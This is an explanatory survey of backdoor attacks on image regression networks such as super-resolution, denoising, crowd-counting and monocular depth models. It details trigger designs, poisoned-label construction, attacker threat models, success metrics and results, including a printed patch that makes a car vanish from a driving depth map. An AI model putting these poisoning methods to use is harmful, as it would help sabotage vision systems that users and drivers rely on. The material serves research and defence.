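# Backdoor attacks on super-resolution and other image regression models

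## Super-resolution networks and classifier backdoors

A backdoor attack tampers with a neural network so that it works normally on ordinary inputs but gives an output of the attacker's choice when the input contains a hidden signal, called the trigger. Most work on the subject concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of categories. Image regression models return numbers instead, very often the pixels of a new image. The standard example is a super-resolution network, which turns a small, coarse picture into a larger, sharper one. Another is a denoising network, which removes the grain from a photograph. Both are image-to-image models.

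In *I2I Backdoor*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024) claimed the first backdoor attack on image-to-image networks, which include super-resolution models, about seven years after the first attacks on classifiers. Others had already attacked image generators such as diffusion models, which work differently. Backdoors in super-resolution models are a practical concern because engineers often run these models as a first step before a classifier or an object detector, as Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025) point out in *BadSR*. They list medical images, satellite pictures and city surveillance video among the uses of super-resolution.

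### How a super-resolution network learns

Developers make training data by shrinking sharp photographs. Each photograph yields a low-resolution input (the LR image) and the high-resolution original that the network should recover from it (the HR image). *Deep Learning Empowered Super-Resolution* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the general process as blurring the image, reducing its size, and then adding noise. Most researchers simplify this to a standard blur or to bicubic shrinking, the ordinary resizing method in photo software.

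Guo and colleagues ran their experiments at a typical scale. They cut HR images into patches of 128 by 128 pixels and shrank them by a factor of 4 to get LR patches of 32 by 32. The factor applies to each side, so a "4x" network produces sixteen pixels for each input pixel.

The network is a function f with adjustable parameters θ. For LR images x₁, …, x_N and their HR partners y₁, …, y_N, training looks for

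θ* = argmin over θ of Σᵢ E( f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ ),

where E is a measure of distance between two images. The usual choice is a pixel loss. The L1 loss averages the absolute differences between predicted and true pixel values, and the L2 loss averages their squares. If the network predicts 120 where the HR image has 130, that pixel contributes 10 to the first and 100 to the second.

Many HR images shrink to the same LR image. Suppose, for simplicity, that shrinking averages each block of 4 by 4 pixels. A block with every pixel at 100 becomes a single pixel of value 100, and so does a block with two columns, or two rows, at 50 and the other two at 150. The network receives only the value 100, so it can only estimate what the original block looked like, however much it is trained.

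A super-resolution network trained with a pixel loss tends to produce bland output. Suppose a certain HR pixel is 50 in half of the training examples that match the input and 150 in the other half. Predicting 100 always gives a squared error of 2,500, while predicting either true value gives an average of 5,000. The network therefore does better by predicting 100, even though the pixel never has that value in the examples. As Zhang and colleagues explain, this is why L1 and L2 training can give overly smooth pictures. Some developers therefore add losses that reward realistic texture. Whichever loss is used, it and the training pairs determine which of the candidate HR images the network favours, so an attacker who can alter either can influence the output.

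### What the model returns, and how people score it

A classifier computes a probability for each category but outputs only the category with the highest probability, an operation called argmax. If a traffic-sign classifier's probabilities change from 0.55 for "stop" and 0.30 for "speed limit" to 0.48 and 0.37, the output is still "stop" and doesn't show the change.

A classifier reduces its scores to a single label, so a backdoor that slightly disturbed its ordinary behaviour could pass unnoticed. An image regression model gives the user every output value, so the same disturbance appears directly as pixel error. For a 32 × 32 colour patch, a 4x super-resolution network returns 128 × 128 × 3 = 49,152 numbers. Measuring a backdoored model's clean quality, meaning how well it performs on inputs without the trigger, therefore requires a measure of how close two images are.

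The most common one is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀( MAX² / MSE ),

where MAX is the largest possible pixel value and MSE is the mean squared error over all pixels. In an ordinary 8-bit image MAX is 255. An MSE of 25 then gives 65,025 / 25 = 2,601, whose base-10 logarithm is about 3.415, and the PSNR is about 34.2 decibels (dB). Higher is better, and halving the squared error adds about 3 dB. For a sense of scale, the five untampered 4x networks that Guo and colleagues trained scored between 26.6 and 31.3 dB on three test sets.

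PSNR does not depend on where the errors are in an image. An MSE of 25 can mean that every pixel is off by 5 levels, which few people would notice, or that 1% of the pixels are off by 50 levels and the rest are perfect, which might be a visible blotch on a face.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) separates those cases better. It slides a small window, typically 8 by 8 or 11 by 11 pixels, over both images and compares their average brightness, their contrast, and how closely their patterns of light and dark vary together. Identical images score 1. A uniform shift of 5 levels changes only the brightness part. A blotch worsens all three parts, but only in the windows it touches, so averaging over the whole image reduces its effect on the score.

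LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) passes both images through a trained deep network and measures how much the internal activations differ at each layer and position. A lower score means the images are more similar. Two renderings of grass with the blades in slightly different places can have a poor PSNR but a good LPIPS score, which roughly matches how a person would judge them.

### A backdoor in a classifier, step by step

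Later work builds on the attack in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The simplest case uses MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The attacker copies randomly chosen training images and adds a trigger to the bottom right corner of each copy, either a bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels. The attacker then gives each copy a false label, such as "3" for an image of a "7", and adds the copies to the training set. Each copy and its false label form a poisoned pair.

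Training then proceeds more or less as usual. The network minimises its total loss over clean and poisoned examples, and the easiest way to do so is to classify digits correctly when the corner is dark and answer "3" when it is bright. Gu and colleagues suggest picturing two parallel networks, one that classifies the digit and one that detects the trigger, with a final layer that lets the second override the first. The attacker cannot add a second network because the user fixes the architecture, so training on the poisoned data has to make one set of weights do both jobs. The researchers found first-layer filters in their digit classifiers that seemed to respond only to the trigger.

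The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's target, and clean accuracy is the test score on images without the trigger. Gu and colleagues tested all 90 pairs of true digit and false target digit. The error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the backdoor failed on at most 0.09% of triggered images. In a variant where each triggered digit became the next one up, clean error was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for the network without a backdoor, so a user who tested on clean digits would have had no reason to reject the backdoored one.

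In the traffic-sign experiments, with a yellow square about the size of a sticky note as the trigger, the model classified 90.3% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs, while average clean accuracy fell from 90.0% to 89.3%. With a picture of a bomb as the trigger, the average fell to 87.1%, and accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A user who checked only the average could easily miss that twelve-point loss. The researchers also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model classified the photograph as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

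Later papers mostly keep this way of measuring. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a systematic comparison of classifier triggers, define the poisoning rate as the number of poisoned samples divided by the size of the original training set. They note that a higher rate plants the backdoor more firmly but is easier to spot and may harm the normal task. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, added a check, the success rate with a wrong trigger, which should be 0% because a model that responds to any odd mark is just fragile.

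### The triggers that later experiments reuse

The bright corner and the yellow square are patch triggers, which overwrite a small region of the image and leave the rest unchanged. Patches are easy for a network to learn but also easy to see, and much of the research after 2017 focused on making triggers less conspicuous.

Chen and colleagues used a trigger that faintly blends a second picture, the key, into the whole original image. Each pixel becomes α · k + (1 − α) · x, where x is its original value, k is the value of the matching key pixel and α sets the strength of the blend. Their keys were a Hello Kitty cartoon and random noise. At α = 0.2, a pixel of 100 under a white key pixel of 255 becomes 131. A stronger blend makes the attack more reliable but the key more visible.

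Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection Backdoor*, used a trigger that looks like a reflection in a window. They added a processed copy of another photograph to the original image, imitating how glass reflects. The reflection may be in focus, blurred because it lies at a different distance, or doubled because a thick pane reflects twice. The attack, known as Refool, reached success rates of at least 75.16% with reflections in less than 3.27% of the training images. It is a clean-label attack, meaning that it leaves the training labels unchanged.

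*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses a warp as its trigger. It stretches images very slightly according to one fixed, smooth map of displacements, so every pixel comes from the original but is a little out of place. At first the networks learned to detect tiny pixel artefacts instead of the warp. Nguyen and Tran fixed this by adding training images with other, random warps and correct labels, so that the network had to recognise the specific trigger warp. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the final model had 94.15% clean accuracy and 99.55% ASR. Human testers failed to spot 38.6% of the warped images, against 8.7% for patches, 2.3% for Refool's reflections and 1.4% for blends. Refool's score is poor for a trigger designed to look natural, although the comparison comes from the paper proposing a rival method.

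The colour trigger in *Color Backdoor* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2023) shifts every pixel by the same amount in a colour space. *Invisible Backdoor Attack Through Singular Value Decomposition* (2024) describes it as natural-looking and able to survive image transformations, since the shift affects the whole picture and can't be removed by cropping or blurring a single spot.

In *I2I Backdoor*, Jiang and colleagues tried the patch, blend, reflection and colour triggers on image-to-image models, and Guo and colleagues tried the same four plus warping. None of these triggers was designed for such models. A classifier can discard a coloured square once it has chosen a label, but a super-resolution network is meant to reproduce the whole scene, including the trigger. If a clean 4x network receives an LR image with a 3 by 3 patch in the corner, it should return an HR image with a 12 by 12 patch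 in the same corner.

### Who the attacker is

Papers on backdoors assume one of two quite different attackers, and their results are hard to compare without knowing which.

In one threat model, the attacker only supplies data. Chen and colleagues assumed an attacker, such as a dishonest member of a data-collection team, who knows neither the victim's model nor the rest of the training set but can add a handful of images to it. Against a face-recognition system with around 600,000 training images, about 50 poisoned ones were enough for an attack success rate (ASR) above 90%. For super-resolution, Guo and colleagues describe an attacker who uploads a poisoned collection of image pairs to public websites and has no influence over how the victim trains. This attacker has to prepare the images using a substitute for the victim's model, and the effect may not carry over. The images also have to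 survive inspection, because the victim has all of them.

The other attacker trains the model and supplies it to the user. In Gu and colleagues' version, the user outsources training to a company or downloads a pre-trained network, then checks the model on private test data before accepting it. The attacker may change the training data, the loss or the learning settings, or write the weights by hand, as long as the model passes the check. Nguyen and Tran gave their attacker the same total control, as did Jiang and colleagues in *I2I Backdoor*, where a malicious provider trains a denoising or super-resolution network and offers it for download.

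An attacker who trains the model is in a much stronger position than one who only supplies poisoned data. The poisoned pairs can be crude because nobody else will see them, and the attacker can monitor quality on clean images during training and correct any loss. The victim has only the model's weights and whatever test images are available, and cannot search the training data as a victim of data poisoning could. Nguyen and Tran therefore set aside all defences that filter training data.

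### Adversarial perturbations

Backdoors differ from adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input, computed to make an honestly trained model fail. Gu and colleagues compare such perturbations to bugs in a non-malicious model, whereas a backdoor is put there by the attacker. An attacker who uses perturbations does not interfere with training, but searches for an input that the existing model handles badly. This usually requires a new search for each image, though a single universal perturbation works on many.

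The attack in *RefSR-Adv* (Dai and Jiang, 2026) shows the difference. It targets reference-based super-resolution networks, which take a low-resolution (LR) image and borrow texture from a reference, a sharp image of something similar. The attack leaves the LR image alone and changes each pixel of the reference by at most 8 levels out of 255. It first adds random noise to the reference, then repeatedly adjusts it to push the output further from what the network produces with the clean reference.

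At 4x upscaling on the CUFED5 test set, the attack lowered the PSNR of the DATSR network's output from 27.76 to 17.12 dB, which means the typical pixel error rose from about 10 levels to about 36. Random noise of the same strength lowered the PSNR by only 0.14 dB, so almost all the damage comes from the search for a harmful perturbation rather than from the noise itself. Another network, TTSR, lost only 3.56 dB. Dai and Jiang attribute this to TTSR shrinking the reference first, which blurs the perturbation.

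Dai and Jiang's attack needed no poisoned data, but it required full knowledge of the network's weights, and they concede that transferring a perturbation from one network to another remains difficult. The attack aimed only to move the output as far as possible from the correct one, not to produce a particular picture. They contrast it with *BadRefSR*, a backdoor attack on the same type of network in which the attacker adds triggers to reference images during training.

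## What an attacker aims for when there is no target class

Dai and Jiang's perturbation only pushed a network's output away from the correct picture, but a backdoor attacker usually wants a more specific result. The attacker of a digit classifier chooses one of ten labels, while the attacker of a super-resolution network can choose any image, or an output that depends on the input, such as the correct picture without the car.

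### Fixed and relative targets

Let f be the backdoored model, x an ordinary input, y its correct output, and A the trigger function, which adds the trigger to an input. Every backdoor attacker needs f(x) to stay close to y.

With a fixed target, the attacker also wants

f(A(x)) = y_T for every x,

where y_T is a single image, map or list of numbers. Du, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Deep Regression Models Against Backdoor Attacks*, define backdoors in regression models this way. In *BadSR*, Guo and colleagues give the equivalent definition for super-resolution, in which the attacker replaces the HR image of every poisoned pair with the same target picture.

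With a relative target, the attacker wants

f(A(x)) = g(x, y),

where g is a rule for changing the correct output. Strictly speaking, a fixed target is the special case in which g ignores both x and y. But the two ask different things of the network. For a fixed target it can disregard the scene once the trigger is present, while for a relative target it still has to work out the correct answer, or most of it, and then alter it.

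| What the attacker wants | Desired output for a triggered input | Target |
|---|---|---|
| One unrelated picture instead of any restored photograph | y_T | Fixed |
| A restored photograph with noise added | y + noise | Relative |
| A quality score or a price that is too high | y + c, or m · y | Relative |
| A crowd count at a chosen multiple of the truth | ρ · y | Relative |
| A car missing from a depth map | 0 inside the car's outline, ordinary depth elsewhere | Relative |

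Jiang and colleagues chose the unrelated picture, an image of a bug, for their attack on denoising and super-resolution networks.

A linear model's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, f·x, so adding a trigger p at strength α changes the output to f·x + α(f·p). The added term doesn't depend on x, so a trigger of constant strength shifts every output by the same amount, which is a relative target. To reach a fixed output B, the attacker has to compute α = (B − f·x)/(f·p) for each input. If B is 10 and f·p is 5, an input that would normally give 4 needs a strength of 1.2, and one that would give 8 needs 0.4. Using 0.4 for both would give 6 and 10. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) uses this formula for α after planting a single poisoned example in the training data. A deep network can produce a fixed output with a trigger of constant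 strength, because it can learn to suppress the rest of the image when it detects the trigger.

### Counting a success without labels

If an attacker wants a classifier to label a triggered "7" as "3", the attack succeeds when the classifier outputs "3" and fails otherwise. A regression model's output almost never matches the attacker's target exactly, so researchers have to decide how to score outputs that are only close to it.

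One option is to measure how similar the output is to the target, as Jiang and colleagues did by computing the SSIM between the output for a triggered image and the target picture. The same approach works for relative targets if the researcher first computes the desired output for each test image.

For models that return a few numbers, Du and colleagues use the attack error, the average distance between the outputs on triggered inputs and the attacker's target. They tested it on gaze estimation, where a network predicts from a photograph of a face which way the person is looking. Four attacks borrowed from image classification reached attack errors between 0.72 and 3.25. With WaNet's warp as the trigger, the attack error was 1.31, and the same outputs were on average 15.90 away from the correct gaze. The attack error means little without that second distance, because a model with no backdoor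 would also have a low attack error if the target were close to where most people in the test set were looking.

An attack success rate (ASR) can be computed for a regression model by counting an output as a success when its distance from the attacker's target is within a set tolerance. In *Backdoor Attack and Defense for Deep Regression*, Li, Kesidis and colleagues (2021) attacked a network that prices financial options, with 1.5 times the true price as the target. They counted a success whenever the predicted price fell between 1.4 and 1.6 times the true price.

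Suppose five triggered inputs all have a true price of 10, so the target is 15, and the network returns 10.8, 13.8, 14.7, 15.2 and 16.3. For these outputs, the ASR is 40% if a prediction must be within 1 of the target to count as a success, 80% if it must be within 1.5, and 100% if any price above 10 counts.

The published results show the same effect. One poisoned network scored 87.6% on the 1.4-to-1.6 band, but it predicted too high a price for 99.97% of triggered inputs. A clean network scored 0.42% on the band and 52.57% on the looser criterion of predicting too high a price, because its small errors go up about as often as down. An attack success rate for a regression model should therefore be reported with its tolerance and a clean model's score.

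Researchers can also use a separate network to judge whether an attack succeeded. In *BadSR*, Guo and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the target in the output. The classifier was 92.42% accurate on its own test set, so the attack success rate (ASR) includes some of its mistakes.

### An early attack on option prices

The work by Li and colleagues predates the image attacks in this area, and its network takes a much simpler input of just five numbers. The network estimates the value of a put option, which gives its holder the right to sell an asset at an agreed price, with a clause that cancels the option if the market price falls to a set barrier. A numerical solver can value such options correctly but slowly, so the network learns to imitate the solver.

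The trigger was a region of the input space, which the attacker defined by narrow ranges of time to expiry, volatility and interest rate. The attacker added training examples from this region with prices set to 1.5 times the correct value. To use the backdoor, a trader could wait until the market moved close to the region and then place fake bids to push the implied volatility into it.

The researchers surrounded the mislabelled examples with correctly priced ones so that the model would not learn to predict false prices for neighbouring inputs. In one experiment, 2,000 mislabelled examples among 200,000 correct ones gave an attack success rate of 97.0% but raised the mean squared error on clean inputs by about 30%. Adding 8,000 correct examples around the mislabelled ones cut that increase to 2.6% and left the attack success rate at 96.5%.

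Li and colleagues describe this surrounding layer as necessary for the attack, but their second experiment, which used a different volatility range, doesn't support this. The 2,000 mislabelled examples alone gave an ASR of 95.2% and a clean error slightly below that of the untampered network. With the 8,000 correct examples added, the ASR fell to 84.9% and the clean error rose.

Their defence searches for inputs where the network and the solver disagree most, by repeatedly adjusting an input in the direction that increases the error. Large errors are normal where training data is sparse but suspicious where there are many training examples. The search found 15,847 distinct error peaks. Only six had more than 500 training examples nearby, and all six were in or next to the backdoor region. Deleting the examples around them removed 1,823 of the 2,000 mislabelled examples and only 24 others.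 Retraining after the deletion left about half as much error in the backdoor region as retraining on the full set, so the backdoor was weaker but not gone.

The defence needs a solver that can price any input correctly. Nobody has an equivalent for photographs, since the LR image alone doesn't determine the correct HR image. Du and colleagues also point out that Li and colleagues tested only their own attack, on five-dimensional inputs.

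### Changing a crowd count

A crowd-counting network takes a photograph and returns a density map of the same size. To make the training maps, annotators mark each head with a dot, and a Gaussian blur spreads each dot into a small bump whose values add up to 1. The values in the whole map therefore add up to the number of people.

In *Backdoor Attacks on Crowd Counting*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2022) assume an attacker who has access to a small part of the training images and annotations but no control over training. The trigger is a picture of rain, stretched over the whole photograph and blended in at 30% strength. The attacker aims to make the network report ρ times the true count on any photograph with the trigger.

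How the attacker makes the poisoned label depends on ρ, the ratio of the poisoned count to the true count. To lower the count, the attacker deletes randomly chosen dots before blurring the rest into a density map, so at ρ = 0.2 a photograph of 200 people keeps about 40 dots. For ρ = 1.2 or 1.5, the attacker adds new dots close to existing heads, because scaling the density map did not hit these ratios precisely enough. For ρ = 2 or 3, the attacker scales the map.

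Sun and colleagues measured success by dividing the predicted count by the true count for each triggered photograph and averaging the results. (Their formula also divides by ρ, but the values they report approach ρ, as the plain ratio should.) These are the averages for five networks on photographs of Shanghai streets, with a poisoning rate of 10% in the attacked networks:

| Training | CSRnet | BayesianCC | CAN | SFAnet | KDMG |
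|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack with ρ = 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Attack with ρ = 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Attack with ρ = 1.5 | 1.38 | 1.48 | 1.49 | 1.43 | 1.44 |
| Attack with ρ = 2 | 1.77 | 1.75 | 1.92 | 1.82 | 1.78 |
| Rain added, labels unchanged | 1.05 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| No poisoning | 1.25 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.84 |

The attack works, but extreme targets are harder to reach. All five networks fell short when the attacker wanted a doubled count, and SFAnet's count was 59% of the crowd when the attacker wanted 20%. Sun and colleagues suggest that the many ordinary density maps in the training set override the few very sparse or very dense ones. They contrast this with classifiers, where the choice of target class makes little difference.

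The last row of the table shows that the effect of a mild target can be hard to distinguish from ordinary error. Rain alone made an untampered CSRnet overcount by 25%. With ρ = 1.2, the backdoored CSRnet overcounted by only 13%, which on its own could not be attributed to the backdoor. The fairer baseline is the network trained on rainy photographs with correct labels, which overcounted by 5%.

Small triggers failed, with a patch of 5 by 5 pixels leaving the density map almost unchanged. A patch mostly disturbs the map around itself, while the count is summed over the whole image. In tests with a snow pattern, larger versions of the pattern came closer to the target. Rain and snow also worked better than a light effect, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the many scattered points in rain and snow.

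The main results report clean error as the average ratio on photographs without the trigger. For ρ = 0.2 at the same poisoning rate, this ratio stayed between 0.93 and 1.05. For SFAnet it rose to 1.17 with ρ = 2 and 1.23 with ρ = 3. The average is a weak check because errors in opposite directions cancel. If two photographs show 100 people each and the network reports 50 and 150, the average ratio is still 1.00.

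The mean absolute error doesn't have this flaw, but Sun and colleagues put most of those values in an appendix. In the main text they report, for example, that a backdoored CSRnet had an error of 92 people on clean images from a denser dataset, which has about 500 people per photograph. The average ratio in that setting was 1.03.

### Removing a car from a depth map

A monocular depth network estimates from a single photograph how far away each visible point is. A self-driving car could use one to judge the distance to the vehicle in front. *BadDepth* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor that makes the vehicle in front disappear from the depth map when that vehicle has a patch on it.

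They first tried a fixed target, training the network to output the same depth map for every triggered photograph. The network learned it, but they judged the result unrealistic and easy to notice, because the map would stay the same while the road changed. So they switched to a relative target, which changes one object and keeps the rest of the scene.

To make a poisoned label, the attacker uses a segmentation network to outline the car that carries the patch, then sets every depth inside the outline to zero. A second network fills in missing depths around the car. The researchers treat a depth of zero as the car's absence, although taken literally it would put the car right against the lens.

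The trigger has to work on a real road, so they printed a white patch, photographed the print, and used the photographed colour for the next version. They repeated this five times. They also rotated, recoloured, resized and shifted the triggered training images, and added artificial fog, snow and frost. The poisoning rate was 10%.

The success measure is d1 inside the target region, the share of pixels there whose predicted depth is within a factor of 1.25 of the reference depth. If a car is 20 metres away, for example, any prediction from 16 to 25 metres counts as accurate. A lower d1 means a more successful attack. On unaltered test images, BadDepth's d1 was between 0.167 and 0.329 across four depth networks. A plain BadNets patch with the same poisoned labels did nearly as well on three of them, at 0.169 to 0.352. BadDepth's extra training variation helped when conditions changed. On the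 BTS network, simulated snow raised d1 to 0.884 for the BadNets patch, which means that attack mostly failed, but only to 0.342 for BadDepth.

Guo and colleagues describe the backdoored networks' scores on clean images as very close to those of the untampered ones. That is fair for d1 but not for the root mean squared error (RMSE), which gives large errors more weight:

| Network | d1, clean model | d1, BadDepth | RMSE, clean model | RMSE, BadDepth |
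|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTS | 0.955 | 0.953 | 2.798 | 3.824 |
| DCDepth | 0.977 | 0.975 | 2.044 | 2.827 |
| IEBins | 0.978 | 0.974 | 2.011 | 3.009 |
| NeWCRFs | 0.974 | 0.964 | 2.129 | 3.405 |

The RMSE rose by between 37% and 60%, while d1 barely changed. This suggests that predictions that were already wrong, or a small number of newly wrong ones, now have large errors. The plain BadNets patch raised the RMSE by at most 18%, so much of the damage seems to come from the extra training variation that makes BadDepth robust.

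For the physical test, the researchers stuck the printed patch on the back of a real car. They had no true depths to compare with, so they reported the difference between the estimates with and without the patch. The difference was 10.23 to 13.86 in ordinary conditions and 6.63 to 10.24 in frost, the least favourable of the simulated weather conditions for two of the four networks. A large difference shows that the patch changed the estimate, but not that the network returned the depth map the attacker wanted. The published figures also don't include a control showing how much the same patch would change an untampered network's estimates. Guo and colleagues note that the patch is conspicuous and that they tested only driving scenes.

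### Whether lower quality is a target

Jiang and colleagues note that an attacker could also train an image-to-image model to return poor pictures when the input contains the trigger. A denoising network, for example, could return a noisier photograph. They regard this as easier and less serious than producing a chosen picture. It could still do harm, for example by making a licence plate unreadable on demand, and it would be a backdoor if training had given the model a response to the trigger that a clean model lacks.

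Without a target class, it is harder to say whether a backdoor is targeted. If the attacker only wants a bad picture, almost any malfunction will do. Blurred, grainy and overly bright pictures can all have the same PSNR, so a drop from 30 to 20 dB can't show that the attacker controlled the result.

Degradation can be a proper relative target if the attacker specifies it in advance, for instance as the correct HR image after a particular blur. The researcher can then compare the output with that blurred image and report an attack error. BadDepth's poisoned labels define an exact change to the depth map, but a low d1 only shows that the depths on the car are wrong, not that they match those labels. A network that placed the car twice as far away would score as well as one that removed it.

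A drop in quality also needs to be compared with a clean model's results on the same trigger, because some triggers degrade the output of models that have no backdoor. The trigger in *BadSR* is an extreme case, because Guo and colleagues compute it by maximising the error of a clean substitute model. If they had counted poor output as success, the attack could have appeared to work on an unpoisoned model.

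## Why one trigger for all images is harder without classes

In an invented example, a clean model returns 20, 100 and 180 for three inputs, and the attacker's one trigger adds the same amount to each output. If the outputs only decide between two classes, with the boundary at 128, a shift of 110 is enough to put all three inputs in the upper class, because the outputs become 130, 210 and 290. The last output is far beyond the boundary, but the label doesn't show this.

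Now suppose the user sees the numbers themselves and the attacker wants all of them to be 150. The three outputs need shifts of 130, 50 and −30, and one trigger can't produce all three. The common shift with the smallest mean squared error is their average, 50. It changes the outputs to 70, 150 and 230, which leaves errors of −80, 0 and 80 and a mean squared error of about 4,267. Without any shift the mean squared error would be about 6,767, so the best common shift reduces it by only a little more than a third.

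The remaining 4,267 is the variance of the three clean outputs. A common shift can move their average to the target, but it leaves them as far apart as before. A stronger trigger doesn't help, because shifting the outputs beyond 50 increases the total error against the fixed target, whereas any shift above 108 works against the classifier.

### Shifts and switches

The same limit applies to whole images. In a linear model, as explained above, a trigger of constant strength shifts every output by the same amount. For a linear image-to-image model F, that amount is a whole picture. For two inputs x₁ and x₂ and a trigger t,

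F(x₁ + t) − F(x₂ + t) = F(x₁) − F(x₂),

so whatever distinguished the two outputs before still distinguishes them. If one photograph shows a face and the other a street, the attacker gets a face and a street with the same pattern laid over both.

Training can change the weights, but a linear model still cannot fit both clean and triggered inputs exactly. Suppose the attacker trains a linear model on the toy example, with equal numbers of clean and triggered inputs and an extra input s that is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The best fit halves the differences between the clean outputs, giving 60, 100 and 140 instead of 20, 100 and 180. Triggered inputs give 110, 150 and 190 instead of 150 for all three. With images, the equivalent would be washed-out photographs for clean inputs, and the target picture with a faint copy of the photograph over it for triggered ones.

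A nonlinear model can avoid the compromise. One possible solution is

output = max(0, y − 200·s) + 150·s,

where y is the ordinary output. Without the trigger, s is 0 and the model returns y. With the trigger, the subtraction makes the first term zero for any y up to 200, and the model returns 150. Many deep networks consist largely of units that compute max(0, ·), so they can represent such a switch, but an image network needs one that works for every output pixel. Training has to make the network detect the trigger, carry that signal across the whole image, suppress the photograph and draw the target, all without disturbing the result when the trigger is absent.

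Relative targets can escape the difficulty. For any target, the mean squared error that remains after the best common shift is the variance of the changes the attacker wants. These are the values for the toy example:

| Target | Changes needed | Best common shift | Mean squared error left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 for every input | 130, 50, −30 | 50 | 4,267 |
| Ordinary output plus 50 | 50, 50, 50 | 50 | 0 |
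| 1.5 times the ordinary output | 10, 50, 90 | 50 | 1,067 |
| Twice the ordinary output | 20, 100, 180 | 100 | 4,267 |

An attacker who wants to add a constant to a quality score, or the same faint pattern to every photograph, therefore needs no switch. Other relative targets are harder. Doubling the output leaves as much error as the fixed target does, because the change depends on the input. Removing a car from a depth map also requires a different change for each scene, but this is still easier than a fixed target because the network can keep most of its ordinary output.

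### Universal perturbations with and without classes

A single pattern that works on many images was already familiar from attacks on honestly trained classifiers. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that one very small pattern could make a classifier mislabel most natural images. A survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2018), states the definition as two conditions on the pattern v:

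‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ and P( k(X + v) ≠ k(X) ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where k(X) is the label that the classifier gives to image X. The first condition limits the size of the pattern. The second requires that the label change for at least a share 1 − δ of images. According to another survey, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), patterns with a norm of at most 4% of the image's norm already changed the labels of around 80% of images or more.

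*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes how an attacker can find such a pattern by going through a set of images one at a time. The attacker adds the current pattern to the next image, runs an ordinary single-image attack to find a further change that alters the label, adds this change to the pattern, and shrinks the pattern if it has grown too large.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute the success of these patterns to correlations in the geometry of decision boundaries. Roughly, the nearest boundary lies in similar directions for many images, so one pattern moves most of them across. In the toy example, all three numbers could cross 128 by going up. The definition also doesn't require the images to get the same wrong label or limit how far they go past the boundary.

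Researchers have since built universal perturbations for regression models, but with a goal that suits shifting every prediction in the same way. *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) describes what it calls the first such perturbations for convolutional regression networks. They target two versions of Monodepth, a network that estimates depth from a single photograph, and the paper reports that these networks are as susceptible as classifiers. More recently, *UniAda* (2026) applied the idea to three driving models that predict a steering angle and an acceleration from a camera image. According to that paper, attacks on regression models normally count as successful when the prediction changes by more than a set threshold.

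By that standard, the toy attack succeeds fully, because a shift of 50 moves all three outputs past a threshold of 40, even though only one of them reaches 150. Results on universal perturbations therefore show that one pattern can disturb a regression model on many images. They provide little evidence about whether one pattern can give all those images the same output, which a fixed-target backdoor requires.

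### A trigger computed from the target image

Jiang and colleagues, in their attack on denoising and super-resolution networks, combined a universal perturbation with backdoor training. Their fixed target is the bug picture, and they begin by searching for a small pattern t that already moves the network's output towards it. For an ordinary input Xᵢ and the target picture Y_b, the search tries to reduce

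L_t = ‖ F(Xᵢ + t) − Y_b ‖₂,

the distance between the network's output for the triggered input and the bug.

The search starts from a random pattern and goes through a small set of images in order. For each image, it repeatedly adjusts the pattern to reduce L_t while the network's weights stay fixed. The pattern left after the last image becomes the trigger for every input. In the experiments, the set contained ten images, and no pixel value could change by more than 15 levels out of 255. The search took between 18 and 128 seconds on one graphics card, depending on the network.

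The procedure resembles the one for classifiers, but a classifier attack can skip any image whose label the current pattern already changes. A regression attack can't skip images this way, because every output is still some distance from the target, so the search keeps adjusting the pattern differently for each image. Going through the images in order also favours the last ones. If the search set the shift to the ideal value for each toy input in turn, it would end at −30 and give outputs of −10, 70 and 150. The actual search makes a limited number of adjustments per image, so the effect should be weaker, but the result may not be the best compromise for all ten images.

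After the search, the attacker trains the network on two tasks together, with the loss

L = ‖ F(X_n) − Y_n ‖₂ + ‖ F(X_b) − Y_b ‖₂.

The first term is the ordinary restoration error on clean inputs X_n with correct outputs Y_n. The second is the distance between the output for a triggered input X_b and the bug. The trigger is now fixed, and training has to teach the network to produce the bug when the trigger is present, which a common shift cannot achieve. Jiang and colleagues argue that the optimised pattern makes this easier because it starts the network in the right direction.

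For comparison, they repeated the training with six other triggers: a single fixed pattern of Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 20 levels, a colour shift, an Instagram-style photo filter, a 16 by 16 pixel patch in the top left corner of a 128 by 128 input, a blend and a reflection. The blend and the reflection mixed the bug picture into the input at a ratio of 0.1, so these triggers contained a faint copy of the desired output.

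### Results on five networks

Jiang and colleagues trained five network designs (DPIR, SCUNet, MPRNet, MIRNet and ESRGAN) with every trigger, once for denoising and once for super-resolution. For denoising, they trained on the 400 images of Color400 and tested on the 8 of CSet8. For super-resolution, they trained on the 100 images of BSD100 and tested on the 14 of Set14. They also tried four ways of weighting the two losses. The tables below use PCGrad, which adjusts the training updates when the two tasks conflict and which they chose for their later experiments.

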